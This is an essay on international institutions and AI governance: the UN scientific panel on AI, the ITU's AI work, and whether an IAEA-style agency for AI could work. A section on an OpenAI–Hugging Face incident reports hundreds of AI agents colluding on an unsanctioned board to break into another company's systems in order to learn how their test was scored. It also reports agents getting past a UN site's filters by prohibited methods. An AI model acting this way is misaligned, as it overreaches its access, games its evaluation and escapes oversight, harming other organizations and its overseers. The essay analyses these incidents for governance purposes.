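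Members met again in the week ending 4 December 2026 but did not reopen the session that could have adopted the rules. Instead, they agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under this outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would make it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks needed afterward (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

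That worry is reasonable, but the compromise gives the opponents much of what they wanted. The original draft set two levels of emission limits, and the charge depended on which level a ship missed. The compromise outline starts with one level and doesn't give its value. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that most parties, including the EU, China and Brazil, had backed the original plan. Leading states were on both sides, and so far those trying to block the rules have done better.

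### Naming the users of chemical weapons

Russia was less successful in blocking a new power at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the 1997 ban on those weapons. The OPCW, which governments modeled on the IAEA, has 193 members. It can send inspectors to any of them, and it offers them help with the peaceful uses of chemistry. But for years its teams in Syria could say only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. A joint OPCW-UN team named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017.

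In June 2018, OPCW members voted over Russian opposition to let the organization identify the attackers itself. The decision needed a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no state had a veto. The organization's investigators later blamed Syria's air force for several attacks, and members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

Repeated attacks in Syria, the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England that March, and the backing of the United States, Britain and France clearly helped win the vote. The outcome may have differed from that in shipping because few governments expected anyone to investigate them under the new power, whereas a charge on emissions would have affected every country that ships goods.

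The ban on biological weapons suggests a scandal alone would not have been enough. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program in breach of the treaty until defectors exposed it. The treaty still has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system of checks because it might reveal commercial secrets.

### Authority scores for 76 organizations

Political scientists have tried to avoid relying on handpicked cases by studying many organizations at once. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues used the written rules of 76 organizations to score each one for every year from 1950 to 2010. The scores measure two ways in which governments give up control. Governments *delegate* authority when they hand it to people who don't take instructions from them, such as judges or a secretariat. They *pool* authority when they decide together and can be outvoted.

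Both scores run from 0 to 1. Each is an average over six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with unpaid dues and making policy. For pooling, a decision gets 0.33 if it requires unanimity, 0.66 if it requires a special majority such as two thirds, and 1 if a simple majority is enough. The researchers then lower the score if governments can escape the result:

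*pooling = voting rule × how binding the decision is × whether states must ratify it*

Suppose an assembly can adopt a fully binding policy by a two-thirds vote. If the policy applies to everyone without ratification, the vote scores 0.66 × 1 × 1 = 0.66. If it binds only the states that ratify it, the vote scores 0.66 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.33. That is no higher than the score for a unanimous decision that binds everyone, because in both cases a government can avoid a rule it dislikes.

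| Average for 51 organizations that existed from 1975 to 2010 | 1975 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Pooling | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Authority therefore grew, mostly after the Cold War, but not everywhere. Among the 76 organizations, pooling rose in 37, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 12, so it is not unusual for governments to take back some control. Most organizations with high pooling scores had them from the start, which matches the early rule-writing powers of ICAO and the WHO.

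The two kinds of authority were only weakly correlated in 2010 (0.14). The IMO is in the top tenth for pooling, but its staff of about 300 mainly support committees of governments. By contrast, the Economic Community of West African States has a powerful court that individuals can use, but its members have kept a veto over almost every policy. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that governments delegate to make cooperation easier in large organizations with many tasks, while pooling depends on whether they will give up their vetoes. That would help explain why the organizations that pool most, such as ICAO and the IAEA, tend to be global ones with a single task.

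But the scores miss some of the most important powers. ICAO began auditing every member in 1999, yet its delegation score stayed stable. The six kinds of decision do not include inspecting a power station or an aviation regulator. Another dataset, *The International Authority Database*, covers monitoring and enforcement, but for only 34 organizations. The published trends also end before the United States blocked the WTO's appeals and left the WHO, though the project's *International authority* page now has scores up to 2019.

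### The organizations that disappeared

For *International Authority* (2017), Hooghe, Marks and colleagues chose 76 organizations using criteria that included a permanent staff of at least thirty, a written founding text and a decision-making body that meets every year. An organization could miss one criterion and still qualify. Their *MIA Dataset* (2017) lists the ITU, ICAO, the WHO and the IAEA, but not Codex or the IPCC. Only two of the 76, an early version of the East African Community and the Soviet bloc's economic organization, were formally dissolved.

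*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers a much wider group and reports a very different result. Of 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) no longer existed by 2015. Half of those 218 lasted less than about twenty years.

| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced by a successor | 61 |
| Dissolved | 58 |
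| Became inactive | 48 |
| Merged or absorbed | 40 |
| Treaty expired | 4 |

The 39 percent somewhat overstates how often cooperation fails, because some of an organization's work usually continues when it is replaced or merged. About a fifth of the organizations were dissolved, became inactive or expired.

This matters because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. People who ask what makes an international body strong will naturally think of the ITU or the IAEA. We would learn little from finding that most such bodies have an expert committee if most of the forgotten organizations had one too.

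The European Commission for the Danube is a good example of a powerful body that few people now cite as a model. Governments created it in 1856 to keep the lower river open to ships. It had its own vessels, police and courts, collected dues, and issued binding regulations without asking its members to approve each one. In these respects it was stronger than any body in the table. It survived the First World War, but its legal powers did not protect it when the balance of power in the region shifted, and governments dissolved it in 1939.

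Famous bodies also differ from most others in ways that help them last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 28 percent of global organizations had ended, compared with 41 percent of regional ones, and that technical and scientific organizations were less likely to end than those dealing with security or economics. Only 2 of the 19 technical organizations that existed in 1914 ended during the First World War or the decade after it, compared with 14 of the other 28. The ITU was among those that survived. Organizations with many members were also more likely to survive, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cautions that successful organizations may simply attract more members.

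Prominence also seems to help organizations survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 major ones that have ended since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organization is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave, but tends to survive the departure of a region's dominant state. Many of those states later return, often after reforms. This is mildly encouraging for the WHO, although the finding concerns regional powers and the WHO has lost its largest government donor.

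An organization can also survive without having much power. The ITU has lasted more than 160 years and still can't stop a government from jamming signals. Neither dataset includes organizations that governments discussed but never founded, such as the international authority over dangerous nuclear work that the United States proposed in 1946. A fair estimate of how often ambitious plans succeed would have to count those too.

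### Who widens a mandate

Scholars disagree about how far governments control the organizations they create. Some argue that states delegate authority to an organization conditionally, as an employer does to an agent, and can take it back. Others argue that officials have their own aims and look for new tasks to justify larger budgets and ensure their organization survives, a view Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traces to sociology.

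More of the cases support the first view. ITU members reduced a full-time radio board to a part-time one. The General Assembly moved the climate treaty negotiations out of the IPCC after two years. In 2024 WHO members refused to let the organization send investigators at short notice, even after a pandemic. At the OPCW, governments themselves proposed and voted for the power to name attackers.

But officials have sometimes acted first. The WHO's staff issued travel warnings during SARS before governments had clearly authorized this. The IAEA's inspectors changed how they decide where to look without asking for new rights, despite Russian objections. In both cases member states could have stopped the officials and chose not to, so these examples fit the first view better than they might seem to. Still, governments were responding to steps they might never have proposed themselves.

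The authority scores show the same pattern. Across the 76 organizations, independent bodies average 0.24 for their role in proposing decisions but only 0.05 for their role in making the final decision. Hooghe and colleagues found only two secretariats that had ever made final decisions, those of the European Coal and Steel Community and the Commonwealth. However, these scores are based on written rules, so they can't capture improvised steps like the WHO's travel warnings.

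## The UN bodies for AI and what they may do

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, a four-page text that created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make binding rules, inspect companies or penalize governments. No state had to ratify the resolution, and the Assembly can change it with another vote.

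The panel began as a recommendation from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up, Minkara writes for the UN's information center in Washington. In September 2024, governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led the talks on how the panel would work.

### What resolution 79/325 allows

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals. Their main task is to publish one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, drawing on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may explain what a licensing scheme would probably achieve but should not tell governments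 to adopt one. They can also issue thematic briefs on narrower subjects. The co-chairs answer to the Assembly in a public session up to twice a year.

The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They discuss subjects such as safe AI systems, human rights and help for developing countries. Two co-chairs then write a summary, which governments do not negotiate.

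The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, goes slightly further because its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These would not bind anyone, but they will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. They are the closest the resolution comes to a first step toward rules.

The resolution does not oblige governments or companies to give the panel information. The panel's members depend on published research and on what people choose to tell them. If a company found that its model deceived testers and kept the result private, the panel might never learn of it. The WHO, by contrast, can ask a government about a rumored outbreak and is entitled to an answer within 24 hours.

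The resolution also provides no new money. The UN must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Companies could therefore help pay for assessments of their own products, although donors' contributions must be public as a safeguard.

The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. The panel's current members serve until February 2029, so the panel could lose its mandate before their terms end.

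### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Negotiators tightened the limits on military subjects over successive drafts. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), noted only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third draft excluded military AI from the scope of the resolution itself. The fourth, from July 2025, extended the limit to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording.

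Governments made similar exceptions for their armed forces in the radio and aviation treaties. Military uses of AI are harder to separate from civilian ones, because the same model can find software flaws for a bank or an army. The panel can presumably study such a model as a civilian product, but it can't assess what an army does with it.

Governments have some say over who sits on the panel but cannot instruct its members. Guterres held an open call for candidates, gave "due consideration" to those nominated by governments, and recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff cannot serve, but the resolution does not exclude people who work for governments or AI companies. Minkara lists government and the private sector among the members' backgrounds. Excluding UN staff but not AI company employees is odd, since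 an AI company has far more to lose from a critical finding than most UN officials do.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish them, and it sets out no procedure for keeping a member out of a discussion. The technology panel under the ozone treaty has both a publication requirement and a procedure for excluding members from discussions.

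Ukraine raised the problem when the Assembly voted on the appointments. Its representative had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, alleging that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Governments voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose one expert without opposing the other 39, and it abstained.

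The staff of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from the UN's technology office, the ITU, and UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency). They arrange meetings and help with the substance of the work when members ask. The panel stated in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that these staff do not direct its science and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The ITU has a stake in the subject because it wants more money for its own AI work, so the arrangement depends partly on members doing the drafting themselves.

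The EU's priorities in the talks had been scientific independence and a place for companies and civil society in the Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, cared more about training, access to technology and a say in future rules. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the bloc told the Assembly that its "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up those aims. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus.

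### How the panel differs from the IPCC

| | AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts | 195 governments |
| Who chooses the scientists | The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them | Governments nominate them and an elected committee of scientists selects them |
| Main reports | Every year | Every five to nine years |
| Government approval | None | Line by line for the summary |
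| Rules for writing and review | Mostly left to the panel | Detailed, and amended many times |

The AI panel works much faster than the IPCC. The Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026. They first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and published a report on 1 July. No government can hold up the AI panel by refusing to agree on a timetable, as several have done at the IPCC. But governments can more easily disown findings that their delegates never approved.

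The AI panel is also far smaller than an IPCC author team. Its 40 members cover seven subjects, from economics to child safety, or fewer than six per subject if they divide the work evenly. They can consult outside experts, but only informally.

When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The IPCC's 1996 dispute supports this advice, because loose rules made an honest revision look suspicious. The AI panel could set out in a few pages who sees a draft and how dissenting members record their views, and it would be better to do this before the first serious dispute.

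### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass in 2025 but asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

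The American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The American mission also holds that no international body can impose centralized mandates that constrain AI, according to *US mission to the UN takes aim at human rights*, by the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will.

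This misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anything because it may not even recommend a policy. The claim makes more sense as a worry about what might come later. The IPCC also began as an advisory panel, and its methods for counting emissions later became compulsory, but only through a treaty. The United States could stay out of an AI treaty, as it stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

The objection may matter more for the panel's access to evidence than for law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the United States is better placed than any other government to make them share what they know. Without US help, the panel has to rely on the companies' goodwill.

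Some developing countries had a different concern. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise and computing power, as a "core issue", and Iran wanted more attention to the views of developing countries. The resolution partly addresses this concern by requiring one co-chair from a developing country and geographical balance among the members. But the panel's job is to assess research, and it has no money to give poor countries for computers.

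### The July report and the Geneva Dialogue

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it.

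The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported growing evidence that agents were already breaking them. The members were less certain about the economy. AI was speeding up drug and vaccine development, but it was unclear whether productivity gains would lead to broader growth, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

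Le Poidevin also reported the panel's estimate that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its own tasks, which are largely software tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but an annual report can still be out of date within months, which is a good reason for the panel to issue briefs as well.

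At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News reported. He was free to give that advice, but the panel must limit itself to the evidence. Ressa came close to that limit when she said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", because how much risk is too much is partly a political judgment.

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates had five days to read the report beforehand. When the General Assembly met with the panel's co-chairs on 19 June, the report was not yet out, and the EU's delegate could say only that the bloc looked forward to it (European Union's *EU Statement* (2026)).

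The Dialogue could not commit governments to anything, since its formal product is the co-chairs' summary. The ITU's AI summit and a forum on the information society brought more than 12,000 people from 177 countries to Geneva that week, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). That turnout is better evidence of interest in AI than of support for governing it through the UN.

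### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That August, METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

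The panel published its first thematic brief, about this incident, as an unedited advance version on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July, so the panel took only two or three months to publish it.

Bengio said researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of AI: a system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now been present together outside a laboratory. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

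The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better passwords and firewalls would not fix that. Safeguards that work today might also fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That seems right when there is only one well-documented case. The agents apparently attacked another company only to understand their own test better, which makes the incident less like an attempt to escape human control. It is still worrying that hundreds of agents would do this for so small a gain.

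Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models without good evidence that people can keep them under control. He also called for national and international standards for the most advanced AI, and for prompt and accurate incident reports in a common format, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (*独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026)).

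On 26 September the researcher Rowan Howard-Jones reported that OpenAI's agents had scanned a public data site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) more than 16,000 times between April and the end of June. The agents seemed to be looking for public information, but when filters blocked their requests, they got around the filters using methods that the site prohibited. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, said this almost counted as hacking. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and had contacted the UN, and that most of the activity it had examined involved routine research tasks.

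UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). UNCTAD could not impose this requirement itself, and no international rule required OpenAI to tell it anything. The public heard of the scans about three months after they had stopped.

Governments that acted did so under their own laws. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Australia was investigating a separate intrusion by OpenAI's agents into one of its government websites. At the UN, governments and technology executives agreed that someone should test and oversee advanced AI but disagreed about who should set the rules (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026).

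The panel cited aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields where people had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports and independent scrutiny. In aviation, though, governments also had a treaty and a council that could write standards for the whole world. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility. The panel will find that idea awkward to pursue because of the ban on military subjects.

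### The ITU's growing work on AI

The ITU has added AI to its mandate through resolutions, without changing its treaty. Its members adopted Resolution 214, their first general resolution on AI, in Bucharest in 2022. The resolution combined European proposals with a draft from Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). In 2024 a standards assembly in New Delhi adopted Resolution 101, which covers the ITU's technical standards on AI in telecommunications.

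A 2019 ITU standard describes how to build machine learning into mobile networks. Like the ITU's other technical standards, it is only a recommendation, though trade law could give it some weight, as it did for Codex standards.

By 2026 the ITU had divided its AI work into practical solutions, skills, and standards and policy, and its secretary-general had asked for more money for this work (ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*). The ITU also takes part in voluntary efforts, such as the pledge to limit AI's effect on the climate that it launched in November 2026 with the presidency of that year's climate conference (ITU, 2026). Companies that sign the pledge promise measurable action in line with recognized standards.

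Before the Doha conference that month, the United States tried to narrow the mandate it had helped to write. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, describes an American proposal to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214 and to prohibit ITU work that supports the governance, regulation or ethics of AI (CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*). African, Arab and European governments, among others, proposed only modest changes. The United States also opposed any change to the ITU's Constitution and Convention, arguing that members could adjust the ITU's direction more efficiently by other means (United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026)).

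The conference agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI but gave it no power to make anyone follow its advice. The announced priorities were secure AI systems that work together, international standards and best practices, and training for developing countries (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They do not include regulation or ethics. That may reflect American pressure, or simply that engineers and telecommunications ministries run the ITU.

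### Efforts outside the UN

People often confuse the panel's publications with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. Governments requested that report at an AI summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts write it, advised by nominees of some 30 governments. It covers only general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers subjects such as farming and culture. Comparing the two can reveal gaps in what each covers, but agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation, because Bengio helps lead both.

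The Safety Report shows how quickly expert concern has changed. Its first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that opinions on losing control of AI varied "greatly", from implausible to likely. Bengio said at the time that agents could not yet do the long-term planning this would require (e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*). In February 2026, a few months before the Hugging Face attack, he told a session on the second edition that autonomous agents were a key emerging risk because they can work for long periods, use passwords and deal with one another (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)).

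In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, used a speech in Shanghai to propose a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presents the organization mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, and it would probably be based in Shanghai. It could have stronger powers than the UN panel if its members wrote them into a founding treaty, but those powers would apply only to the countries that joined. If the United States did not join, the organization, like the UN panel, could not oblige the American government to open OpenAI's records.

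## Proposals for an AI agency with binding powers, tested against the record

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for the most advanced AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The UN's scientific panel on AI has none of these powers.

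Researchers had already proposed many such institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by function, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions and running joint research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four institutions: a commission to assess AI, an organization to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project.

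Some of these bodies would need authority over governments, while others would mainly need money. A joint research laboratory, for example, can work without any government accepting new duties. Sorting the proposals by the power each body would need is more useful for comparing them with bodies like the ITU or the IAEA.

### From assessment to limits on development

The mildest proposals are for assessment only. France and Canada suggested a counterpart to the IPCC in 2018, and the UN panel now does much of that job. Maas and Villalobos describe a broader 2023 plan by Mulgan and others for an observatory that would also keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. The UN panel has neither. Their review also reports doubts about copying the IPCC, because almost two decades of international climate assessments came before it and because researchers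 who study digital technology often can't get companies' data.

Common standards have more support from governments and companies. In Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to a shared framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models, even during training. These commitments are voluntary, and Google, Meta and Chinese companies did not sign.

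An agency could also certify that a country regulates AI properly, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Wasil and colleagues list this among the common proposals. Robert Trager of Oxford and others published a version in 2023 in which governments would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. The idea comes mainly from researchers, and no major government appears to have taken it up.

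People who want inspections usually cite the IAEA. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI suggested a similar body for AI in 2023. In September 2026 a candidate to lead the UN called for governments to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The 20 countries that called for a global oversight body on AI chose the softer word "verification", which could mean sending inspectors or only checking documents. The body they called for resembles one that Anthropic had proposed, according to Hallas (2026) in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*.

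The most demanding proposals would limit AI development itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" to stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would track advanced chips from factory to user, license large users and require limits built into the chips, though some of this hardware is not ready. One co-author works for the campaign group PauseAI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). By early December 2026 governments had produced declarations but no such agreement.

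The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is more modest. In it, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

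The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown in July. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman also said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). These statements make it hard to argue that the industry would reject every limit. But the letter made its request to a government that opposes global controls.

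### Government positions in late 2026

That September, President Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). At the Security Council's meeting on AI, the heads of major AI companies pleaded with the UN to set controls (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same meeting that the United States completely rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no reason to pause development and wanted countries to make their own rules (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, 2026).

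China does not oppose international oversight as long as it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But neither China nor the United States signed the September call or the Paris declaration.

The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other directly. In late September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, just after the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders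 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Britain, France and Japan had not signed the September call when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. All three governments signed a less demanding text in Paris. Its signatories only saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", whereas the September call proposed exploring a new institution.

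### Would an IAEA for AI work?

Nuclear inspectors measure plutonium and uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power that companies use to train models. The largest training runs need thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Inspectors would therefore have relatively few places to visit.

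The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Suppose a modern chip can do 10^15 of these a second but averages 40 percent of that speed in practice. With 10,000 such chips, the training run takes:

*10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days*

An agency that could account for nearly all advanced chips would know who could do this. But Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to finish the same run in under two months.

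The number of chips worth hiding also shrinks over time. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, 100 chips could do the work of 10,000 after four years. A nuclear inspector would face a similar change if the plutonium needed for a bomb fell from 8 kg to 80 grams.

A finished model is also a file that anyone who has it can copy. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run some of them on ordinary computers. Counting chips could help an agency detect the training of the largest new models, but it would do little about models that are already public.

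An agency would also need to offer countries something in return for inspections. It might offer access to chips or advanced models, since Gomes reports that only 30 countries host public cloud centers with the processors AI needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a plan called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. This could attract countries with few chips, but the United States would have much less reason to join. Free models would also weaken the offer, just as direct sales of reactor fuel undercut the IAEA's fuel bank.

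Neither the United States nor China has agreed to inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American nuclear plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China could similarly see a cap on AI development as a way to keep it in second place, particularly while the United States restricts its access to chips. Both governments would agree to inspections only if they feared an unrestrained race more than losing it.

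Private ownership need not prevent international inspections. The IAEA's agreements are with governments, which then require their companies to admit inspectors, and German and Japanese power companies accepted this in the 1970s. But governments would first need laws giving them access to AI companies' records and data centers. Companies would also have good reason to worry about leaks, because a spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model, whereas one who photographs a centrifuge still has to build it.

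Penalties would be harder to arrange. The IAEA refers breaches to the Security Council. If an AI agency did the same, the United States and China, which have the most AI to inspect, could veto UN sanctions against themselves. The agency would need a different penalty, such as cutting off access to chips or foreign markets, and other governments would have to be willing to impose it on a superpower.

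Supporters of the nuclear analogy can reply that safeguards also started in poor conditions. In 1957 the IAEA had few inspection rights and its leading members were deeply hostile to each other, yet it eventually gained access to civil nuclear plants in most countries. Large data centers are easier to find than secret laboratories. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works on the analogy, argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

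The best argument against the analogy with the IAEA is that an AI agency would have to start with the kind of inspection the IAEA has never been able to demand. The IAEA inspects only a few civil plants in the United States and China, and the most dangerous AI systems will probably come from those two countries. Better technology for tracking chips can't solve this problem of access. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, gave the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) a different reason why an IAEA for AI was unlikely, which was that the technology's spread is hard to control.

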